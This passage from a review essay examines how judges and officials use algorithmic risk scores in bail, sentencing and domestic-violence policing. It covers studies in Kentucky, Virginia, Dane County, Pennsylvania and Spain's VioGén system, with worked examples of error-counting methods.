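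About nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence in advance, so some of the resistance in these figures may have come from prosecutors rather than judges. Staff were also less likely to fill in the risk form when a plea deal already specified the sentence.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Virginia introduced the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to say which influenced judges. Kentucky happened to introduce them separately. Its courts were already using a risk score for bail when the legislature attached a recommendation to it in June 2011.

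The score came from twelve questions and ran from 0 to 24. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints the points for each. If the new charge is a low-level felony, the man arrested for the hardware store burglary would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for his misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. His total of 11 would make him a moderate risk. If he also lacked a settled local address (2 points) and a verified means of support (1 point), he would reach 14 and count as high risk. A pretrial officer told the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the score, and the judge decided on bail within minutes.

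The 2011 law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. This was a big change, because 90% of cases were low or moderate risk and judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of them. A judge who disagreed could still set money bail by giving the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

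The law allowed Albright to test the effect of a recommendation by itself. If judges use recommendations only as information about risk, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If a recommendation also protects a judge from blame, lenient bail should have become more common, but only for people at low and moderate risk.

Her model of blame is simple. Let m be the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested, and B the blame the judge expects if that happens. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and J what it costs the judge to have jailed him. The judge sets money bail if

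mB > dJ.

Say m is 20%, d is 50%, and J is 1. If B is 3, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release, the judge expects to share the blame for a bad outcome, so B falls to 2. The left side drops to 0.4, and the judge releases the defendant even though his risk hasn't changed.

### What happened at the cutoff

After June 2011, the share of low- and moderate-risk people who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from about 31%. The share didn't rise for high-risk people.

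That comparison covers everyone below the cutoff. To measure the effect on cases near the cutoff, Albright compared people who scored 13, and got the recommendation, with people who scored 14, and didn't. Judges treated these groups differently before the law, because one was labeled "moderate" and the other "high", so she subtracted the gap before the law from the gap after it. She did the same at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides.

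| Gap in lenient bail between people on either side of the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low or moderate risk (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40%.

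The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. Albright used the second row to estimate how often judges had already been using it. The label "low" instead of "moderate" had about 80% as much effect before the law as after it (7.9 against 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the recommendation's estimated effect, but to no less than 4.6 points. She therefore estimates an increase of 30 to 40% for marginal cases, down from 50% in her 2024 draft.

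The exact size is uncertain because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March 2011, which left her less than three months of data from before the law. But she also has evidence that doesn't depend on the 80% estimate. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had a score of 0, with no record of any kind. A judge learns nothing new from seeing such a person labeled "low risk", yet lenient bail for this group rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

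### Is it really about blame?

Albright's results are strong evidence that a recommendation affects judges' decisions beyond the information it provides, but weaker evidence that concern about blame is the reason. Judges may have felt obliged to follow the legislature's wishes, regardless of how they thought voters would react. Having to give a reason for money bail may also have had a small effect, even though any short phrase was enough. Either explanation would produce the same pattern at the cutoff as concern about blame.

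Public statements by judges and their critics fit the blame explanation. Albright quotes a report that New York City judges routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. If fear of blame explains the results, the same tool could make judges more lenient when it recommends release and harsher when it recommends detention, without changing what they think of the defendant.

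Stevenson and Doleac (2018) point out that judges also have to keep their jobs. Judges in Kentucky run for election and those in Virginia depend on the legislature for reappointment, and research has found that judges give harsher sentences as reelection approaches. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported reform, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. But New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the way judges are selected matters.

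### A large effect and a disappointing reform

In Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 report, the same Kentucky law looks like a failure. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

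These findings are compatible with Albright's, partly because the two studies count different things. Albright counts bail decisions, while the 4-point figure measures how many people left jail. Someone who would have paid a $500 bail benefits when the judge drops it, but would have gone home either way. Judges had also been so strict that they set lenient bail in fewer than 50% of cases even after its use rose by half. Kentucky's judges therefore followed the recommendation much more than chance or habit would explain, but much less than the legislature wanted.

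The effect also differed by race. In her 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received lenient bail at nearly the same rate. Afterwards, white defendants were more likely to get it than Black defendants with the same scores and recommendation.

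Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants changed their behavior less. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller. A statewide rule can thus widen a racial gap even if every judge applies it the same way to Black and white defendants, because judges in some places adopt it more readily than judges in others.

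### Judging the judges' overrides

Neither state's records show whether judges were right to override the tool. Finding out requires knowing how their choices would have compared with the tool's. Angelova and colleagues estimated this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

The city's tool gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Going by the published shares, about 84% of recommendations were to release, so the two kinds of override were about equally common. Judges were harsher than the tool in about ten of every 100 cases and more lenient in about nine.

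Judges accepted advice to release much more often than advice to detain, which seems to support the blame explanation. But they might have released most people with low scores without any recommendation, so these rates can't replace a comparison like Albright's.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges weren't penalized for being strict or lenient. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores had been released instead, perhaps only 14 would have done so. The judge's choices would then have led to two more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's, with the same number of people in jail.

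The judge jailed some of those 80 low-scoring people, so the selective labels problem applies here too. The city assigns judges to cases roughly at random, and Angelova and colleagues used the records of judges with different release rates to estimate how the jailed people would have behaved if released. The result depends on these estimates, but several estimation methods gave similar answers.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm, even though they overrode it about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

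This is much harsher criticism of judges than Virginia's records support, and the law is one reason to take it seriously. Virginia's judges could legitimately weigh a young man's culpability, whereas bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct. They might have shown mercy anyway, but Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups of defendants of the same race, age, education and seriousness of charge. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings or only new violent crimes, so judges don't seem to have done badly on one kind of misconduct because they cared more about another.

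### What the better judges noticed

The better judges made good use of facts the algorithm didn't have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release people when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating circumstance or the charge involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly even though it sounds like a reason to expect missed hearings.

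Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what mattered when they decided on money bail. The better judges put much more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had any money, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In practice, the better judges more often ordered treatment or counseling, and the weaker ones more often set money bail. Money bail is a clumsy way to act on risk because release then depends on whether defendants can pay, however dangerous they are.

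Weaker judges also overreacted to bad outcomes. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other people with low scores, but misconduct among the people they released didn't detectably change. Algorithm aversion would produce this pattern. The better judges were much less prone to it.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group of judges, using only the facts that the algorithm had. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, so whatever else they noticed was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as New York's judges had in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues.

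The two groups were similar in experience, politics and demographics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. That is too little evidence to base a hiring policy on, since the better group was only a tenth of the 62 judges studied, or about six people. The finding that most judges lost accuracy by overriding is firmer because it rests on many more judges.

Preventing all judges from overriding the score would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also waste the skill of the best judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the few useful facts missing from the score, such as the defendant's finances. That seems worth trying, although they did not test whether the weaker judges could learn to do it.

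Pretrial officers, who advise the city's judges, could recommend overriding the tool if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly all of these recommendations were to detain someone the tool recommended releasing.

### Pooled results and a child-abuse hotline

Results are slightly better in reviews that combine many studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found lower incarceration after courts and agencies adopted risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of defendants were incarcerated before, about 39% would be afterwards. The odds ratio for recidivism was 0.85, which would lower a 30% rate to about 27%.

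Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though most reformers would welcome a fall from 50% to 39%. The reductions are doubtful mainly because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places often adopt a risk tool as part of a campaign to reduce the jail population, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole campaign's effect to the tool. In Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac had a comparison group, the effect on incarceration disappeared.

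Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but they too reported a shortage of good studies. Results from Virginia and Kentucky suggest why such effects are easy to miss. In Virginia, the racial gap grew in the courts that used the tool most, but the statewide average did not show this. In Kentucky, the gap came mainly from differences between judges.

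Evidence from child protection is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which hundreds of social workers used an algorithm in real time to decide how to respond to reports of child abuse. The experiment found that human oversight of the tool can make decisions fairer and more efficient.

Staff at the Allegheny County hotline also did fairly well when a technical fault displayed wrong scores, which they were less likely to follow. Court records almost never allow such a test, because they show that a judge followed a high score but not whether the score was a mistake that a careful reader would have caught. Judges might not do as well as the hotline staff, whose job is different and who can seek more information about a family before deciding.

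### Do judges rely on risk scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court studies don't suggest judges rely too much on the tools or use them as a shortcut. They cite judges' high override rates and the declining influence of Virginia's tool, and they think this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias.

Judges don't simply do what the tool recommends. A Kentucky judge, for example, overruled two-thirds of recommendations. Virginia's experience is also good evidence against the idea that deference must grow with time, although it comes from one state and a check box that judges could ignore without explanation.

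But judges can override a tool often and still rely on it too much. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges were poor at telling which recommendations to reject, so they probably accepted some wrong ones that a better judge would have caught. Settling the question would require a count of the cases in which judges followed the tool despite clear evidence against it, and none of the court studies provides one.

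Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reference list also omits Albright's study, which is the hardest to reconcile with their conclusion. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when a recommendation appeared, even in cases where it gave them no information about the defendant. This isn't necessarily over-reliance either. If fear of blame had been making judges too harsh, the recommendation may have improved their decisions, and Albright's results concern bail rather than what defendants did next. She does show that part of the decision passed from judges to the people who chose the cutoff. That cutoff was a political choice. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched judges' existing habits would have applied only to scores below 4, but the legislature set the cutoff at 14.

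The cutoffs are also a concern because a single point on Virginia's scale reflects very little difference between people, yet crossing a cutoff by one point was associated with a sentence about 23% longer. Judges could have found the exact score a few pages away. Those who gave the box so much weight relied on a label more than the underlying numbers could justify, which is at least a mild form of automation bias.

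Officials with less independence than judges may defer much more. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency stopped its risk tool from recommending release. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Officers there almost never released anyone against a recommendation to detain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reassurance therefore shouldn't be extended to probation officers, jail staff or others who need a supervisor's permission to disagree.

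## The randomized trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

The first randomized trial to test a modern risk tool on real bail decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran it from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool was the PSA, whose creator, Arnold Ventures, helped pay for the research.

### Even and odd case numbers

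In Dane County, officials called commissioners decide on bail. A commissioner can release someone on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. Anyone who can pay cash bail goes home. Wisconsin's procedure for holding people without bail is so burdensome that commissioners don't use it, so the realistic way to keep someone in jail is to set bail high.

Each hearing took three to seven minutes, and a commissioner might hear 20 to 40 in an afternoon, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. If the case number was even, the commissioner and both lawyers also received a printout with the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation from the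 county's grid, while the software blocked staff from printing one for odd-numbered cases. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they came in, so nobody could steer a particular defendant into either group.

Randomization mattered because the county was making many other changes at the time. It had cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48 and had started sending text reminders of court dates.

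PBS Wisconsin reported on one hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The official deciding the case said it was "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

### Counting errors that nobody can see

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, using only each person's first arrest. They treated cash bail as a prediction that the person would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, and measured new crimes mainly by new arrests. A false negative is someone who got a signature bond and was arrested again. A false positive is someone who got cash bail but would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond.

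Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives. They can still work out how much the number of false positives differs between the two groups, for example if each group has 100 defendants.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (correct release) | 55 | 57 | +2 |
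| Cash bail (outcome on a signature unknown) | 25 | 24 | −1 |

Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Call that number N. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a false positive. There were 55 correct releases without the PSA and 57 with it, so there were N − 55 false positives without it and N − 57 with it. Whatever N is, the two additional correct releases mean two fewer false positives. In this example, the PSA prevented three errors per 100 cases, one false negative and two false positives.

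If a false positive is L times as bad as a false negative, the change in the total cost of errors is

(change in false negatives) − L × (change in correct releases).

Unlike the New York simulations, this calculation doesn't require guessing how people would have behaved if a judge had decided differently. But it assumes that the PSA affected defendants' behavior only through the bail decision, and the report by Greiner and colleagues gives two reasons to doubt this. Commissioners usually mentioned the PSA aloud, so defendants often heard about it. More importantly, staff who supervised released defendants normally used the grid's supervision level in PSA cases and their own judgment in the others. If the grid's levels prevented more arrests than the staff's choices did, the calculation would wrongly attribute that reduction to the bail decisions.

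### More agreement, but no fewer errors

Without the printout, the commissioners' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. With it, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, either overall or separately for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

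*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts for a slightly earlier version of the same data. Signature bonds went to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and 705 of the 948 in the group with it. The printout therefore seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many got it.

Among the 705 defendants released without the PSA, 211 had a new arrest and 494 didn't. With the PSA, 202 did and 503 didn't. With L = 1, the formula gives a fall in the error rate of 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants, which should narrow the margin somewhat, and they call their estimates "relatively precise". Still, a margin anywhere near that size means the result is consistent with either a useful improvement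 or real harm.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases. He told the researchers that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and that it had improved his decisions. When they asked how he would react if the trial showed it had no effect, he said, "I'd be astonished." His answers are a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask officials whether a tool helps them.

Hanson also didn't use the PSA quite as its designers intended. He looked first at the score for missing court and the missed hearings behind it, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, which the prosecutor didn't always know. He gave little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude. He also gave less attention to the grid's recommendation than to the scores, because he doubted the recommendation was based on evidence. The main analysis therefore measures agreement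 with a recommendation that the main decision maker partly disregarded. Kentucky's recommendation, which had a much larger effect on judges, came from the legislature rather than from a local grid like Dane County's.

### The PSA without a commissioner

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions. This is harder to answer because no defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, but the data can still give a range. Suppose a commissioner disagrees with the PSA in 32 of 100 hearings.

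- In 20 cases, the PSA recommends cash bail but the commissioner orders a signature bond. Five of these people have a new arrest and 15 don't.
- In 12 cases, the PSA recommends a signature bond but the commissioner orders cash bail. Nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature.

In the first 20 cases, following the PSA would have avoided five false negatives but added 15 false positives. In the other 12, it is unknown whether the person would have had a new arrest if released. If none of them would have, following the PSA would have avoided 12 false positives, for an overall result of three more false positives and five fewer false negatives than the commissioner. If all 12 would have, the overall result would have been 15 more false positives and seven more false negatives. Following the PSA would have meant more unnecessary bail whatever those 12 people would have done,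 but the total number of errors could be anywhere from two fewer than the commissioner's to 22 more.

The real data followed a similar pattern. When the PSA's recommendation differed from the commissioner's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, with no clear reduction in false negatives. Among non-white defendants, it would also have led to significantly more errors in total.

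How much this counts against the PSA depends on L. In the invented example, the total loss from the PSA's errors would be at least 3L − 5 greater than the loss from the commissioner's, so the commissioner is certain to be better when L is above about 1.67. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested values of L from 0.01 to 100. After allowing for chance, they found evidence that the human alone was better when L was at least 1.78, but they couldn't tell which was better at lower values.

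A threshold of 1.78 is fairly demanding, because it means treating an unnecessary demand for bail, which some people can pay, as nearly twice as bad as a new arrest. The estimates Chouldechova cites instead make a false negative at least 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. For someone who accepts those estimates, the trial doesn't settle whether the commissioner or the PSA decides better.

Combining the two didn't help much either. The best simple rule the researchers found was to show the PSA only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. It would have prevented about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing the PSA.

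They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, already old when the study came out. The model chose between bail and release using the same facts as the PSA. It was also harsher than the commissioners, with substantially more unnecessary bail in every group and generally no significant difference in false negatives. This isn't a fair test of what language models can do now. The model had only those facts and one prompt, while the commissioners had a police affidavit and arguments from two lawyers. Much stronger models now exist, and this experiment doesn't show how one of them would do with the whole file.

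### The final results

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and they describe their findings as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final results. Yet a summary of the final results had been available since January 2024, when Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported them to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

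The full data confirmed that the PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. The change was clear for people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6.

| Decision, for a new-arrest score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher bail | 23% | 25% |

In cases with the PSA, 28% of defendants had a new arrest, compared with 27% in cases without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either. The trial found no detectable harm from the PSA and none of the improvements the county had hoped for.

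Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if given cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same either way.

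If the second explanation is right, even a perfect forecast could hardly have reduced crime, because the commissioners had no effective way to act on it. An accurate tool could still have spared harmless people from bail they couldn't afford, which might have reduced days in jail, but no such reduction appeared. The final summary compares outcomes rather than decision errors, so the analysis of errors still depends on the interim data.

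The county expanded the PSA to routine use before anyone knew whether it worked. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that from January 3, 2020, staff would print a PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final results came four years later. Nothing suggests that anyone was hiding bad news, since the follow-up alone took two years.

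### Can a trial change how much a judge relies on scores?

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticize such trials for treating each case as independent. The same person decides all the cases, and how he uses a score may depend on how many scores he has seen before. A commissioner who gets scores in only half his cases might ignore them all to keep his decisions consistent.

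Suppose that when a commissioner disagrees with a tool, the chance that he follows it anyway is

0.2 + 0.4 × (share of his cases that come with a score).

Suppose a judge follows the tool in 40% of the cases where they disagree during a trial that shows him scores in half his cases, but would follow it in 60% if he always saw scores. If the tool recommends bail 10 percentage points more often than he would set it on his own, the trial would measure a 4-point increase in bail from showing him scores, while permanent use would raise it by 6 points.

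The trial could also overstate the effect of permanent use. Raji and Liu consider a judge who stops responding after too many high-risk warnings. Permanent use would bring more warnings, so it would have a smaller effect than the trial found. They also consider a judge who loses trust after seeing the tool make mistakes, though they concede that this case fits bail poorly, because judges often don't learn the outcome of one decision before making the next and never learn what a jailed person would have done. How much a judge relies on a tool could therefore depend on its accuracy and on how many people it rates as high risk, both of which researchers can choose.

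To see how much this might matter, Raji and Liu ran simulations with the Dane County data. Changing how often simulated judges saw scores changed the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. These simulations aren't evidence of how Hanson behaved, because the researchers built the assumed behavior into them. An earlier test by Imai and colleagues had found no sign that one case influenced the next. Raji and Liu reply that the test couldn't detect an effect of the overall share of cases with scores, because it only shuffled the order of the cases and left that share at half.

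The criticism seems right in principle, and Hanson's account supports it. He told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing its results in cases where he didn't have them. If he learned from the PSA what to look for, his decisions could have improved in both groups, and the trial would not have measured that improvement.

Raji and Liu recommend randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. That would prevent much of the problem, but it requires a court with many judges. It wasn't possible in Dane County, where one man heard most of the cases.

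### Why the human did better here than elsewhere

The Dane County results seem to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that nine in ten bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. The most important difference is probably how each study compared judges with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had their algorithm release as many defendants as each judge did, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues took the PSA's recommendations as they were, including how often they called for bail. Under the second approach, a judge can beat a tool that recommends bail too often by setting bail less often, even if he is no better at telling who is risky. If Dane County had changed its grid to recommend bail less often, the PSA alone might have looked better, although its weak predictions would have limited the gain.

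The number of people making the decisions also matters, because Hanson may be as good as the few judges who beat the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city. He also had arguments from both sides, and the tool predicted poorly in his county, so it was easier to beat. But the trial doesn't show that he was good at spotting the tool's mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended bail and cases where it didn't, and found no clear sign that the printout helped him override the recommendations correctly.

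The two studies also measured different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues counted both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct, while the main Dane County analysis counted only new crimes. New crimes are a slightly odd test of the commissioners' cash bail decisions, which focused mostly on whether the person would come back to court. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, though, because the PSA was also too harsh in the Dane County analyses that used other outcomes.

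A similar trial in Utah suggests that whether the PSA is harsher than a judge depends heavily on the place. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In 52.7% of cases without the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. With the PSA, this fell to 46.1%, and the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether the decisions improved depends partly on one's view of cash bail, and the more harmful one considers it, the better the PSA looks.

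Following the PSA more closely would have meant more bail in Dane County, where commissioners already released about three-quarters of defendants on a signature bond, but it meant less bail in Utah.

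## Interviews, surveys and audits of tools in daily use

Court records and trials can show whether a score changed a judge's decision, but rarely why, or whether the judge looked at the score. Interviews can provide some of this information, although people don't always know or admit their reasons.

In interviews, American judges mostly say they are free to ignore risk tools. Police and prison staff in Spain reportedly change the computer's answer in only about one case in twenty. Dutch probation officers disagree with their tool in about one case in five, yet for seven years neither they nor their managers noticed that two formulas in its software were swapped.

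### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to build a risk tool for judges. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument reached the courts ten years later. It turns facts such as age, gender and prior convictions into a score from 0 to 18, but judges never see it. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a presentence report on the defendant's background. If the score is in the middle, the form shows "NA".

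*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other officials, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

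The judges' most common reason for ignoring the tool was that it didn't help them. After hearing more than 100 public comments, nearly all hostile, the commission had removed the most controversial features, including the display of the score. The remaining version shows the same two-word message for the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants. It is also meant to change how often judges order presentence reports, but none of those interviewed wanted to order them more or less often. In Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, the reports mostly contain facts that a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk person facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

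Pruss describes this as algorithm aversion with organizational causes. But some judges had never heard of the tool, so their failure to use it doesn't look like aversion. It would count as under-reliance only if following the recommendation would have produced better sentences, and a slow report with little new in it might not have done so. More than half of the judges wanted different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending. Among four judges who strongly supported risk tools in general, only one regularly used this tool.

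Professional pride did come up. Nine judges said, without prompting, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven considered their own sentencing better than other judges'. These answers are a reason to be cautious about anything judges say about their own motives.

Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. She reasonably argues that they probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues, since some judges declined because they knew nothing about it. The commission's own data also show that the tool didn't change how often judges ordered reports. Pruss, who discloses that she has supported campaigns against such technology, concludes that risk tools in general cost a lot and achieve little. Her interviews support that conclusion for this tool, but Kentucky's recommendation did change bail decisions.

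### Citing a score when it helps

Bail judges have less time than sentencing judges, so a single risk score is more useful to them. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of those courts. Court staff and lawyers most often said a hearing lasted five minutes. One judge said that when he had no time to read the file, he turned straight to the page with the score.

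In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" the score and gave a brief reason. Esthappan concludes that they cited scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. They did so partly because they feared being blamed for a release, a motive Albright also suspected in Kentucky.

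Several examples don't fit the claim about harshness, though. One judge detained a man with a low score because the man had used a high-capacity magazine, which the tool didn't count. But the same judge rejected a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Another judge said he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. The interviews are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that this makes their decisions harsher. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews don't measure the effect on outcomes and suggests studying courtroom transcripts to do so.

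Being selective can also be sensible. The magazine was a specific fact about danger that the tool had missed. But most of the judges thought it acceptable to set a score aside whenever the charge seemed serious, and New York's judges gave too much weight to the current charge.

Surveys suggest that judges follow these tools more closely than they did in Kentucky, where they overruled most recommendations to release. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Kentucky's judges may be unusual, but a survey measures only what judges believe about their own habits, and "often" is vague.

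Many judges also know little about the tool they use. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, cites a survey of Virginia judges in which only 29% were "very familiar" with their tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. She also describes research that attributes about 60% of the COMPAS violence score to age. A judge who doesn't know this might think a 19-year-old's "high risk" label describes his character, even though she would normally treat his youth as a reason for leniency.

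### VioGén and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer assesses her risk using VioGén, a national system the Interior Ministry has run since 2007. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, describes how it works. The officer gathers information from the woman, the suspect and any witnesses, then marks which of 39 risk indicators apply. VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, from "not appreciated" (no noticeable risk) to "extreme". Officers repeat the assessment with a second form, within 72 hours if the level is extreme and every 60 days if it is low.

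Each risk level comes with its own police measures, which range from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button for the woman, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

Before the result becomes final, VioGén prompts the officer to accept it or choose another level. An officer who changes the level has to give reasons. Officers accept the automatic result about 95% of the time. The ministry's book cites this figure while stressing that the assessment doesn't depend on a mere machine. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by an organization that examines algorithms, uses the same figure to argue that the algorithm is in effect making the decision.

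Both sides rely on a single 2014 study. Police adopted the 39-indicator form in 2016, so the study's figure describes how officers treated an older version. It also doesn't separate increases in the score from decreases. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch mention only that officers can raise a score, but the ministry's book says they can assign any level they consider appropriate.

A VioGén score that is too low can leave a woman with too little protection. About 45% of cases get the lowest level. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the audit looked at 126 murdered women and found that 55 had received protection that proved insufficient. The murdered women without children had automatically received lower scores than those with children. The ministry replied that VioGén only supports an expert officer's evaluation, and that research has validated its indicators.

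These deaths are a good reason to investigate VioGén, but they can't show how accurate it is. Suppose 100,000 women report violence, and the tool gives 90,000 of them a low rating and 10,000 a high rating. If one in 10,000 women with a low rating and one in 1,000 with a high rating are killed, there are nine deaths in the low group and ten in the high group. Nearly half of the murdered women would have had a low rating, even though women with a high rating were ten times as likely to be killed. To find out whether VioGén does better or worse than this, or whether it underrates women without children, auditors would also need data on the women who survived.

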